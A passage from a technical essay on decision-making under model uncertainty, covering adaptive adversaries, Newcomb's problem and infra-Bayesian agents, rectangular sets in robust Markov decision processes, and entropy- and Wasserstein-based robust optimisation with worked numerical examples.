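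The learner cannot know beforehand which action is the trap. The adversary can set the trap on whichever action the learner is more likely to choose first, so the learner's expected policy regret is at least 499.5, and about half the number of rounds in general. Arora and colleagues proved that against an adversary with unlimited memory, no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The obstacle, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, is that one early action can determine every later outcome.

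Arora and colleagues showed that limiting the adversary's memory removes the obstacle. An adversary has a memory of size m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m before it. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) classifies an oblivious adversary as having a memory of size 0. If the learner also incurs an extra loss whenever it changes its action, the memory is of size 1, because the loss then depends on the previous action too.

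For any such limit, Arora and colleagues gave a general method that turns a bandit algorithm with sublinear standard regret into one with sublinear policy regret. The limit helps because past actions eventually stop affecting the losses. Suppose m is 3 and the learner repeats each action for 100 rounds before it reconsiders. Actions taken before a block can affect the losses only in its first three rounds. In the other 97, the learner sees what it would have lost in those rounds if it had taken the same action from the start, which is the kind of loss policy regret uses as its comparison.

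The limit on memory only stops a single action from affecting the losses forever. The adversary can still set the losses as harshly as before. Where one action can do permanent damage, a proof that relies on bounded memory guarantees nothing about how well the learner will do.

### Newcomb's problem

In some environments, the imagined nature knows the agent's policy and a real person or machine also predicts it. That person or machine responds by a known rule instead of doing as much harm as possible. Aryal and colleagues mention human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle will behave.

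The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or take both that box and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars (two-boxing). A highly accurate predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, recommends two-boxing because the choice can no longer change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the contents, recommends one-boxing.

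Aryal and colleagues use smaller sums, with 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or 0 in the opaque one. If a maximin agent considers both predictions possible whatever its own policy, it will take both boxes, because that guarantees at least 1, while taking only the opaque box could yield 0. The agent's set of models is too large because it includes models in which the predictor is wrong about what the agent will do.

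Infra-Bayesians remove those models with the device mentioned earlier, an infinite reward for any wrong prediction, which they call the Nirvana trick.

| Choice | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, original payoffs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, original payoffs | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box, with the trick | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-box, with the trick | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

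With the trick, the agent takes only the opaque box. Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes in decision theory.

One critic called this a philosophical shell game and asked why the wrong predictions aren't simply crossed out, instead of being given infinite value and then ignored. I think the critic is right that the trick does not explain why the agent should one-box. The reason to one-box comes entirely from the assumption that the predictor is accurate, and crossing out the wrong predictions for each policy would give the same worst cases of 10 and 1. The trick is convenient because it allows the same set of models to be used for every policy.

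The two methods can also disagree. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Consider an agent that takes only the second box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty. If nature chooses a wrong prediction, the second box is empty and the agent collects 1. Because the agent never sees a full box, its choice can't expose the error, and it doesn't get the infinite reward. Its worst case is therefore 1, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes. Crossing out the wrong predictions by hand would instead have given 10 to the first agent and 1 to the second.

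The missing condition is called pseudocausality, and it requires that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. A little noise restores it. Suppose the mechanism that fills the box does the opposite of what it should 1 percent of the time. A wrong prediction then has some chance of being revealed, and 1 percent of an infinite reward is still infinite, so nature must predict correctly. The agent that takes only a full box now has a worst case of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, compared with 1.1 for the agent that always takes both.

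That calculation works only if the reward is infinite or very large. If the reward for a wrong prediction is 10, nature can mispredict the first agent and limit its payoff to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. This is less than the second agent's 1.1, so always taking both boxes is the better choice under the maximin rule. The reward would have to be at least 892 for the first agent's worst case to reach 9.91.

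In Newcomb's original problem, the trick merely reproduces evidential decision theory with wrong predictions ruled out, but infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory differ in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for 100, and after heads it pays the agent 1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An evidential agent that has just seen tails refuses, because paying now only loses 100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it judges the whole policy from before the toss, when being willing to pay is worth 450 on average.

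### A test with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads this policy and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This probability equals p when α = 1, and it is 0.5 for every policy when α = 0.5.

With payoffs of 10 or 0 in one box and 1 in the other, the agent's expected reward is

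**11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).**

The reward rises with p if the accuracy α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is lower. The best policy is therefore to one-box above 0.55 and two-box below it, and the agent consistently did so. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 2.

The test shows that the program can choose a policy when the environment depends on that policy. It tests worst-case reasoning only weakly, because the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's exact accuracy. The models already included the policy's effect on the prediction, so any agent that maximised the formula above would have made the same choices.

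The worst case matters if the agent is unsure of the predictor's accuracy, α. Suppose it knows only that α is between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing then guarantees an expected payoff of 5 and two-boxing guarantees 2, but one-boxing with probability ½ yields 5.5 at every accuracy, which is the best guarantee. If the agent can rule out accuracies below 0.6, one-boxing guarantees 6 and becomes the best policy.

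## Whether nature's choices in different situations are linked

At the crossroads, a single number p linked nature's choices for the two actions. Links can also run between states. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse where every floor has the same surface. The robot may not know how slippery the surface is, but it can rule out any model in which one floor is slippery and the next is not. A modeller who ignores the link gives nature extra models to choose from, which can lower the agent's guaranteed value. Modellers often ignore links anyway, because a problem without them is far easier to solve.

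### Rectangular sets

Nature's choices can be independent in two standard ways. A set of transition probabilities is sa-rectangular (rectangular by state and action) if nature can choose the probabilities for each action in each state independently of its other choices. It is s-rectangular (rectangular by state) if nature can choose independently at each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The term "rectangular" fits because two numbers that vary independently, each within its own range, fill a rectangle when plotted against each other.

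Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit the sa-rectangular model to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and the main study of s-rectangular sets to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013. Grand-Clément traces the sa-rectangular idea back further, to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. (Economists arrived at rectangularity for a different reason, which the section on updating explains.)

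A set of models is s-rectangular if combining any two of its models, by copying one at some states and the other at the rest, always produces a model that is also in the set. The warehouse set is not s-rectangular, because combining "slippery everywhere" with "slippery nowhere" produces a building with only some slippery floors, which is not in the set. The crossroads set is s-rectangular because p affects only one state, but it is not sa-rectangular because p fixes the probabilities for both actions at once.

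### Solving the problem backwards

When nature can choose separately at each state, the value v(s) of starting in state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

**v(s) = max over the agent's odds at s, of the min over nature's choices at s, of the average of r + γv(s′),**

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. If the set is sa-rectangular, each action has its own minimum and the agent simply picks the action with the highest one. If the set is only s-rectangular, the agent may have to randomise, and each state poses a small game.

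For example, a working machine can run fast, earning 10 a day with a 0.1 to 0.5 chance of breakdown, or slowly, earning 7 a day with a 0 to 0.1 chance. A broken machine never earns anything again. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Nature always picks the highest chance of breakdown, because a broken machine is worth less than a working one. Solving the equation starts with the guess that a working machine has no future value, and each answer then goes back into the equation as the next guess.

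| Round | Run fast | Run slowly | Value of a working machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 14.5 | 7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Limit | 26.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The nth round gives the best worst-case value with n days left. The agent should run the machine slowly until the last day, then run it fast, since any damage won't matter afterwards.

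The rounds converge because each one shrinks any error. Suppose two guesses about the values differ by at most d in every state. For any action and any transition probabilities, the average of r + γv(s′) then differs by at most γd. This bound holds for every choice the agent and nature could make, so taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot increase the difference. When γ is 0.9, the error therefore falls by at least a tenth in each round, and after 50 rounds the machine's value is within 0.2 of the limit.

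Convergence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the equation uses nature's worst choice at each state separately, and nature must be able to make all those choices together. A rectangular set allows this. Grand-Clément explains that once the agent has fixed a policy that depends only on the current state, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its "actions" at each state are the transition probabilities it may pick there. An ordinary decision process is easy to solve because its controller can choose at each state without restricting later choices elsewhere. Nature has that freedom only if the set is rectangular.

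*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (Wang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that only the extreme points of a rectangular set matter for the worst-case values of policies, which is why the machine example needed only the ends of each range. If the set is also closed and convex, Grand-Clément shows that the agent never needs to randomise over more actions at any state than one plus the number of independent ways in which nature can vary the probabilities there. At the crossroads only p can vary, so two actions would be enough even if there were ten to choose from.

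### One parameter in two states

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows what the agent gives up when a modeller ignores a link between nature's choices. The agent starts in one of two states, each with probability ½, and makes a single decision. The payoffs in both states depend on the same number p, which lies between 0 and 1. In the first state, the sensible action pays 1 − p on average, and the alternative loses 1 for certain. In the second state, the agent can pass, which pays 0, or gamble, which pays 2p − 1 on average.

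The worst value of p for the agent is 1 in the first state, where the agent then gets nothing, and 0 in the second, where the gamble loses 1. If nature can choose p separately in each state, the agent's best reply in the second state is to pass, and its guaranteed value is 0.

If nature must use one p for both states, the agent can do better by gambling half the time in the second state. Its expected payoff is then

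**½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼**

for every p. The gamble pays best when the first state pays worst, so it works as a hedge, like the coin toss in Ellsberg's urn. Unlike the coin toss, it protects the agent in a state that the agent is not in when it gambles. A robust Bellman equation cannot find this hedge, because it evaluates the second state without considering what the same p would do in the first.

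Ignoring links can exaggerate the worst case more when a problem has many steps. Some agents judge a plan by its conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst share λ of outcomes. Grand-Clément shows that this amounts to taking a worst case over models in which no complete sequence of events is more than 1/λ times as likely as under the agent's best guess. Suppose λ is ½ and the agent loses 1 for every tail in ten tosses of a fair coin. Nature can at most double the probability of any sequence, and the worst expected loss is about 6.2. If a modeller applies the same factor of two to each toss separately, nature can make every toss land tails, and the loss is 10. The second version is rectangular and easy to solve, but it describes a much more pessimistic agent.

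### Starting points, memory and computation

A link between states can make the best policy depend on where the agent expects to start. If the agent in the two-state example knows that it will start in the second state, it should always pass, because gambling half the time has a worst case of −½. If it has an even chance of starting in either state, it should gamble half the time. If the second state has a probability of 80 percent, it should gamble one time in eight, which guarantees 0.1. No single policy is best for all these cases. Grand-Clément proves that among closed, convex sets, only s-rectangular ones always allow a policy that is best from every starting distribution, whatever the rewards. (The change in the agent's preference once it learns its state is a failure of dynamic consistency, which the section on updating discusses.)

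A link between states can also make memory useful, even when p can take any value from 0 to 1. At the crossroads, memory no longer helped once p had that full range.

Grand-Clément demonstrates this with two states, A and B. From either state, the next state is A with probability p and B otherwise, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent bets on whether the state will change. Betting on "stay" gives a reward of 0 if the state stays the same and −1 if it changes, while betting on "move" gives 1 if the state changes and −1 if it doesn't. An agent without memory does best by betting on "stay" two-thirds of the time in both states, which loses ⅓ per step on average for every p.

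An agent with memory can follow the same policy for two steps and then use what it has seen. If the first transition led to A, it chooses "stay" in A and "move" in B from then on, betting that the next state will be A. If the first transition led to B, it does the reverse. Its average loss on later steps is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. The table gives total values starting from A with γ = 0.9. I added the last two rows to show how much the link affects these values.

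| Nature's freedom | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| One p for everything, agent with memory | at least −2.66 |
| One p for everything, agent without memory | −3.33 |
| A separate p for each state | −3.33 |
| A separate p for each state and action | −10 |

When nature can choose separately for each state, memory no longer helps, because what happened in A gives no information about B and the set is convex. When nature can also choose separately for each action, every bet loses 1 at every step. All four rows use the same range for p.

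The most serious difficulty is computational. Even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method.

Grand-Clément's proof uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller earns 1 on each visit to the home town, and nature sets the probability of taking each road. One rule links nature's choices in different towns. The probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out. Under this rule, the traveller returns home after at most n steps on average. Nature therefore does best with a tour that visits every town once and returns after exactly n steps, which holds the traveller's total value to 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 1.54 for ten towns with γ = 0.9. Nature can achieve that figure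 only if the map has such a tour, and deciding whether one exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. Without the rule, nature could choose separately in each town, and its problem would be an ordinary decision process.

Links add much less difficulty when the agent knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only of the rewards. The rewards don't affect how often the agent visits each state, so its total value is a sum of rewards weighted by those visits. For a finite list of possible reward schemes, a linear program finds the best policy, however the rewards in different states are linked. The policy may still depend on the starting point, but it doesn't need memory. This assumes that the agent cannot see its rewards as it goes, because it could otherwise learn which scheme it was facing.

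### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement looked for a model that would keep some links and still be easy to solve. They assume that a small number of underlying factors drive all the transitions. Each factor is a probability distribution over the next state, and the transition probabilities for action a in state s are a weighted average of the factors:

**P(s, a) = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uᵣwᵣ.**

The agent knows the weights u, which depend on the state and the action, but not the factors w, which are the same for every state and action.

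For example, a patient's health might follow either a "recovery" pattern, in which the probability of being well next month is between 0.7 and 0.9, or a "decline" pattern, in which it is between 0.1 and 0.3. One treatment leads to the recovery pattern 60 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time. In the worst case, the patient is well next month with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 under the first treatment and 0.28 under the second. If nature makes the recovery pattern less favourable for one treatment, it does so for both.

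This form alone doesn't make a problem easier, because any set can be written this way with one factor for each pair of state and action. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore add the condition that nature chooses each factor from its own set, independently of the others. They call this condition r-rectangularity, where r is the number of factors. They prove that, under this condition, an efficient algorithm can find an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomisation, and that taking the maximum or the minimum first gives the same result. In two numerical examples, their policy did better than one based on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the best-guess model. They concluded that factor models are less conservative.

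Later work casts doubt on that explanation. The algorithm assumes that the reward for a step depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, under this assumption, replacing the factor set with the smallest rectangular set containing it does not change the worst case of any policy that depends only on the current state.

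The patient example suggests why. If being well is always worth more than being ill, the worst case makes both patterns as unfavourable as possible, whatever the patient's current state and treatment. Nature would choose the same patterns in every situation even if it were free to vary them, so linking its choices does not change the worst case. The link matters only if the worst choice differs between situations. It does in the betting game, because a move to A is good for some bets and bad for others. That game is itself a factor model with a single factor, but its rewards depend on the next state.

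The better results in the two numerical examples must therefore come from differences in which transition probabilities the sets allowed at individual states, not from the links themselves. If the s-rectangular set had been the smallest one containing the factor set, its policy would have had the same worst case. Factors can still be worth using, because estimating a few shared distributions may justify narrower ranges than estimating every transition separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues accept that such models are useful for describing uncertainty but see little practical need for them as an alternative to rectangular sets.

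If rewards can depend on the next state, factor models lose their computational advantage too. Grand-Clément proves, with the help of ChatGPT, that evaluating a single policy is then NP-hard even with one factor. In the proof, nature chooses a probability distribution over the people in a network and draws one person at each step. The agent earns 1 unless two successive draws are different people who know each other. Nature does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. With γ = ½, the agent's worst-case value is 1/k, where k is the size of that group, so computing the value is at least as hard as finding k, which is NP-hard.

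### How much linking the Bellman equation allows

These examples don't rule out that some other kind of linked set always works with the robust Bellman equation. Grand-Clément rules this out for closed, convex sets by proving that the equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular.

The proof relies on a condition that Grand-Clément and colleagues call simultaneous solvability. It requires that, for any assignment of penalties to the possible transitions, a single model in the set is worst at every state. The two-state example violates this condition, because p = 1 is worst in one state and p = 0 in the other. If a set violates the condition, the equation gives a wrong answer for some choice of rewards.

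A set that is not convex can fail to be rectangular without changing the worst case. Suppose there are two states and one action, and nature chooses the probability of moving to the first state from each of them. Let the set consist of the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½). This set is not rectangular, because it allows ½ for the first state and 0 for the second in separate pairs but does not contain (½, 0). Adding (½, ½) to the four corners does not change the worst case, since one of the corners is always at least as bad for the agent.

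The equation also works for more linked sets when rewards do not depend on the next state. For instance, the weights in a factor model may be uncertain as well as the factors, provided that nature chooses the weights separately for each state and action. Some states may also follow a factor model while the others are s-rectangular. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that every such policy has the same worst case under a rectangular set as under the linked one. In all these cases, the equation works only because the links do not affect the result.

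To benefit from a link that does matter, the agent needs another method. One approach adds to each state a record of the choices still open to nature. Suppose the agent passes through the first state of the two-state example before reaching the second, and p is either 0 or 1. The record for the second state then has three possible entries, which are that both values remain possible, that only 0 does, or that only 1 does. With the record included in the state, the agent can again work backwards. Researchers call a set k-rectangular if the record never needs more than k entries for any group of states. (Limits on how often nature may depart from a reference model, which a later section covers, can be handled in this way.)

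The method has two drawbacks. If p can be any number between 0 and 1, the record has infinitely many possible entries. The agent must also see which probabilities nature chose at each step, but in most applications it sees only the resulting state. For example, an agent that observes one slip on a wet floor learns something about the surface but not the exact chance of slipping.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also point to approximation methods and to algorithms designed for sets of a particular shape. Another option is to solve the rectangular problem and treat the result as a lower bound, because the link only removes models from nature's set. The bound may be low, and the resulting policy may gain nothing from the link. In the two-state example, the rectangular solution is to pass every time in the second state. That policy still guarantees only 0 when nature must use the same p in both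 states, so the modeller would need a different policy to guarantee the 0.25.

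## Limiting nature by distance from a reference model

In most of the examples so far, nature's set was given, for instance as a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the chance of heads. An agent often has no such range, only a single best guess, such as a distribution fitted to past data. It can build a set by treating the guess as a reference model and admitting every model within some distance of it. The resulting set depends on how the agent measures distance and the maximum distance it allows.

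### Three measures of distance

Let q be the reference model and p a rival. The relative entropy of p with respect to q, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

**R(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes z of p(z) · log(p(z)/q(z)),**

with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two models agree. It is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out, so no set of finite radius contains such a p.

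Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event:

**TV(p, q) = the maximum over all events B of |p(B) − q(B)|.**

Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture the two models as piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

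**W(p, q) = the minimum over all transport plans of the average distance that probability moves.**

Suppose that, under the reference model, a river's yearly peak is 1 metre with probability 0.9 and 2 metres with probability 0.1. The table shows the highest probability nature can give to the water reaching various heights when each set has a radius of 0.1. (The radii are in different units, so the table doesn't show that one measure is stricter than another overall.)

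| Set | 2 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative entropy | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein, in metres | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

With relative entropy, nature can make floods that are possible under the reference model much more likely, but it cannot add new kinds. With total variation, it can move a tenth of the probability anywhere, to a 20-metre flood as easily as to a 2.5-metre one. With Wasserstein distance, the farther it moves probability, the less it can move.

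The zeros in the second row are a serious problem if the reference model is the record of past peaks, because every admitted model then gives a new record zero probability. If the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside the set whatever the radius, and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. One remedy is to swap p and q in the formula. Nature must then keep every outcome that the reference model allows but may add others. At a radius of 0.1, it can put up to 9.5 percent of the probability on new levels, however high. None of these distances accounts for how much water the valley can supply, a kind of limit that the next section covers.

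### Distributionally robust optimisation

Operations researchers call the maximin rule distributionally robust optimisation when it is applied to losses instead of utilities. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

Early work mostly used sets of that kind, which fix a few averages and leave everything else open, so they can be very loose. For example, the river above has a mean peak of 1.1 metres. Someone who knows only this and that levels are never negative cannot exclude a 22 percent chance of the water reaching 5 metres, because a river that peaks at 5 metres 22 percent of the time and at 0 otherwise has the same mean. More data on the mean would not rule this out. A set defined by distance from the reference model can shrink until it contains only that model.

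If a loss changes by at most L for each unit that the outcome moves, its worst-case expected value over a Wasserstein set of radius r exceeds its expected value under the reference model by at most L · r. For example, if flood damage rises by at most 50 for each extra metre of water, a radius of 0.1 metres adds at most 5 to the expected damage.

The radius can change the decision as well as the size of the loss. Suppose an investor must divide one unit of money between two assets with estimated payoffs of 16 and 14. If the investor puts a share d into the first, the worst-case expected payoff over a Wasserstein set of radius r is

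**16d + 14(1 − d) − r · √(d² + (1 − d)²),**

where r uses the ordinary straight-line distance between pairs of payoffs. Putting everything into the first asset guarantees 16 − r, and an even split guarantees about 15 − 0.71r. The even split is the better of the two once r exceeds 3.4. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that, as the radius grows without limit, it becomes optimal to divide the money equally among all the available assets. Extreme caution therefore leads to a sensible-looking portfolio here, but only because the investor has no safe alternative. If cash were available, the investor would hold nothing else once r was large enough.

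### A penalty in place of a boundary

A set with a sharp edge treats a model just inside it as fully admissible and a model just outside it as irrelevant. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule without an edge. Nature may choose any model p, but the agent's score goes up by θ times the relative entropy of p:

**V = the minimum over all p of { the expected value of u under p + θ · R(p‖q) }.**

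Here u is the utility of the policy's outcome, and θ is a positive number. When θ is large, nature's penalty for departing from the reference model is so high that the agent almost maximises expected utility under q. When θ is small, the agent is very pessimistic.

This minimum has a closed form. Let Z be the expected value of exp(−u/θ) under q, and define a tilted model p* by

**p*(z) = q(z) · exp(−u(z)/θ) / Z.**

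The tilted model raises the probability of outcomes with low utility and lowers the probability of outcomes with high utility. For any p, the definition of relative entropy gives

**R(p‖p*) = R(p‖q) + (expected u under p)/θ + log Z.**

Multiplying by θ and rearranging shows that the quantity nature minimises equals −θ · log Z + θ · R(p‖p*). The last term is never negative and is zero only when p is p*. Nature therefore chooses p*, and

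**V = −θ · log E[exp(−u/θ)],**

where E is the expectation under the reference model.

Consider a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model.

| θ | Feared chance of winning | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |

At θ = 1, the value of 0.38 is the sum of the expected payoff under the worst-case model, 0.27, and the penalty, 0.11. As θ approaches zero, the value falls to 0, the worst outcome possible under the reference model. The rule then becomes the crude comparison of worst outcomes described in the first section.

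Rare disasters can bring this about even at values of θ that look large. Suppose Harsanyi's New Yorker faces the same payoffs as before and the reference chance of a crash is one in ten million. At θ = 200,000, the feared chance of a crash is about one in 67,000, and the New Yorker flies because Chicago is worth 97 and New York 20. At θ = 100,000, the feared chance is about one in 450, Chicago is worth −120, and the New Yorker stays at home. Halving θ makes the crash about 150 times as likely in the feared model because the tilt is exponential.

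Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, contrast this penalty with a fixed limit on relative entropy. The fixed limit allows the same set of models whatever the agent plans to do, whereas the penalty leads to larger distortions when the stakes are higher. If the bet pays 10 instead of 1, a limit of 0.11 still gives a feared chance of 0.27 and a value of 2.7, while the penalty rule with θ = 1 gives a feared chance of 0.00005 and a value of 0.69. An agent using the penalty rule therefore prefers the bet that pays 1 to a sure 0.3, but prefers a sure 3 to the bet that pays 10. This reversal violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, because dividing both options' payoffs by 10 is the same as mixing the options with a constant 0. The penalty rule is therefore not a maximin rule over any fixed set.

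In return, the agent gets a guarantee that weakens gradually as the true model moves away from the reference model. Since V is a minimum over all models, the policy's expected utility under the true model is at least V minus θ times the true model's relative entropy. If the bet's true chance of winning is 0.4, its relative entropy is 0.02, and at θ = 1 the expected payoff is at least 0.36. A maximin agent whose set leaves out the true model has no comparable guarantee. The penalty also helps with decisions in many steps. One entropy limit for the whole sequence generally produces a set that is not rectangular, but with the penalty the agent can still work backwards, because relative entropy adds up over the steps.

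### Doubt about the model or dislike of risk?

Ranking policies by the closed form −θ · log E[exp(−u/θ)] is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/θ) under q, so an agent who trusts q completely but is more averse to risk would make the same choices. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes this equivalence for decisions over time, where θ corresponds to a risk-sensitivity parameter σ = −1/θ.

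For the same reason, the rule doesn't automatically explain Ellsberg's urn. If the reference model gives each colour a probability of a third and nature may distort the draw itself, the bets on red and black have equal value. Ellsberg's pattern appears only if nature is limited to distorting the composition of the urn. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to an urn with no black balls and an urn with sixty. The bet on red is worth 2 in both urns, so nature can't lower its value. The bet on black is worth 0 in one urn and 4 in the other, so its value at θ = 1 is about 0.67. The bet on black or yellow likewise keeps its value of 4, while the bet on red or yellow is worth about 2.67. The player now makes the usual choices, because the model separates the known odds from the unknown ones.

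Strzalecki gave axioms for the penalty rule and linked its parameters to observable choices, so a researcher can in principle measure θ from behaviour.

### Variational preferences

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found a family of rules that includes both maximin and the penalty rule. An agent in this family scores a policy by

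**the minimum over all p of { the expected value of u under p + c(p) },**

where c is a convex function that is never negative and has a lowest value of zero. If c is zero inside a closed, convex set and infinite outside it, this is maximin expected utility. If c is θ times relative entropy, it is Hansen and Sargent's rule. For two agents with the same utility function, the one with the lower c is at least as averse to uncertainty, because nature can reach every model at least as cheaply.

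*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) uses this family to separate an agent's uncertainty about which of several theories is right from its suspicion that all of them are wrong. The paper calls the theories structured models. Every other distribution is an unstructured model, which has no scientific argument behind it and serves only to guard against errors in the theories. The function c(p) measures the distance from p to the nearest structured model.

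When relative entropy is the distance, the agent applies the penalty rule to each structured model and takes the lowest score. Suppose the structured models put the chance of winning the bet between 0.4 and 0.6. Plain maximin over these models values the bet at 0.4. If the agent also fears that the models are wrong and has θ = 1, the value falls to 0.29, and the worst-case chance of winning falls to 0.20.

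Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe an agent with an infinite θ as neutral towards misspecification. Such an agent may know that its theories are simplifications, but it does not take this into account in its decisions. The ordinary maximin agent is neutral in this sense, because it is cautious about which of its theories to believe but does not allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

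### How large should the set be?

*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) warns that an agent who allows for too many kinds of error may learn little of value from the analysis. The radius or θ has to be set somehow, most obviously from data.

One way to limit nature is to use a confidence region. If a player has won the bet 50 times in 100 plays, a 95 percent confidence region for the chance of winning runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, so the worst case is 0.4. After 5,000 wins in 10,000 plays, the region runs from 0.49 to 0.51. Relative entropy with p and q swapped suits this method. Kuhn and colleagues report that the set it defines contains exactly the distributions that pass a standard test of fit, the G-test, at a chosen level. They also report that if the set's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations, the worst case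 in the set gives the least conservative confidence bound on the expected loss when N is large.

Wasserstein sets work in a similar way. The reference model is the distribution of past outcomes, and its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution tends to zero as independent observations accumulate. Known bounds on how fast this happens let the agent shrink the set's radius as the record grows. In the limit, the agent solves the ordinary problem under the true distribution. A set that fixes only the mean and variance does not shrink to the true distribution, however long the record, because other distributions have the same mean and variance.

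Economists who use the penalty rule often rely on detection-error probabilities instead. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, imagine a statistician who sees N observations and guesses whether the reference model or the feared model produced them, picking whichever makes them more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance of guessing wrong, averaged equally over the two models. It is one half if the data cannot separate the models and close to zero if they nearly always can. The agent should set θ so that the feared model is hard to detect.

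For the bet at θ = 1, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.27, compared with 0.5 under the reference model. With 20 plays on record, the error probability is about 14 percent, so the worst case is a reasonable fear. With 100 plays, the error probability is below 1 percent, and the player should choose a larger θ.

Anderson and colleagues apply this to investors with N = 200 quarters of data. In the model the investors fear, the average of the random shocks to the economy is lower by a constant g, measured in standard deviations. The error probability is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds g√N/2.

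| Shift g | Detection-error probability after 200 quarters |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.240 |
| 0.20 | 0.079 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 |

In their models, g is also the extra return per unit of risk that investors demand because they distrust the reference model. In quarterly US data, the total extra return per unit of risk is about 0.25, and ordinary risk aversion explains only a small part of it. A shift of 0.1 would be hard to detect in fifty years of data and account for a good part of the rest. A shift of 0.25 would account for all of it, but the error probability would be only about 4 percent. Anderson and colleagues conclude that plausible doubts about the model explain a substantial fraction of the premium on shares, but not all of it. In their model of a household that saves against uncertain income, shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to a θ of about 0.114 and 0.057.

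The same θ does not suit every problem. Anderson and colleagues find that a given θ produces a worst-case model that is easier to distinguish from the reference model in an economy where changes in growth persist than in one where they do not. An agent who uses θ to express doubt about its model should therefore reset θ for each environment. If θ expressed risk aversion instead, it should presumably stay fixed.

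These methods replace a number that means little by itself with one that people can discuss, but someone still has to choose it. The theory doesn't determine whether an error probability should be 10 or 20 percent, or a confidence level 95 or 99 percent. A model can also be hard to distinguish from the reference model without being at all plausible. And all three methods rely on past data. If someone builds a dam upstream next year, nobody can estimate the size of the change from the river's past peaks, however many were recorded.

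### Info-gap theory

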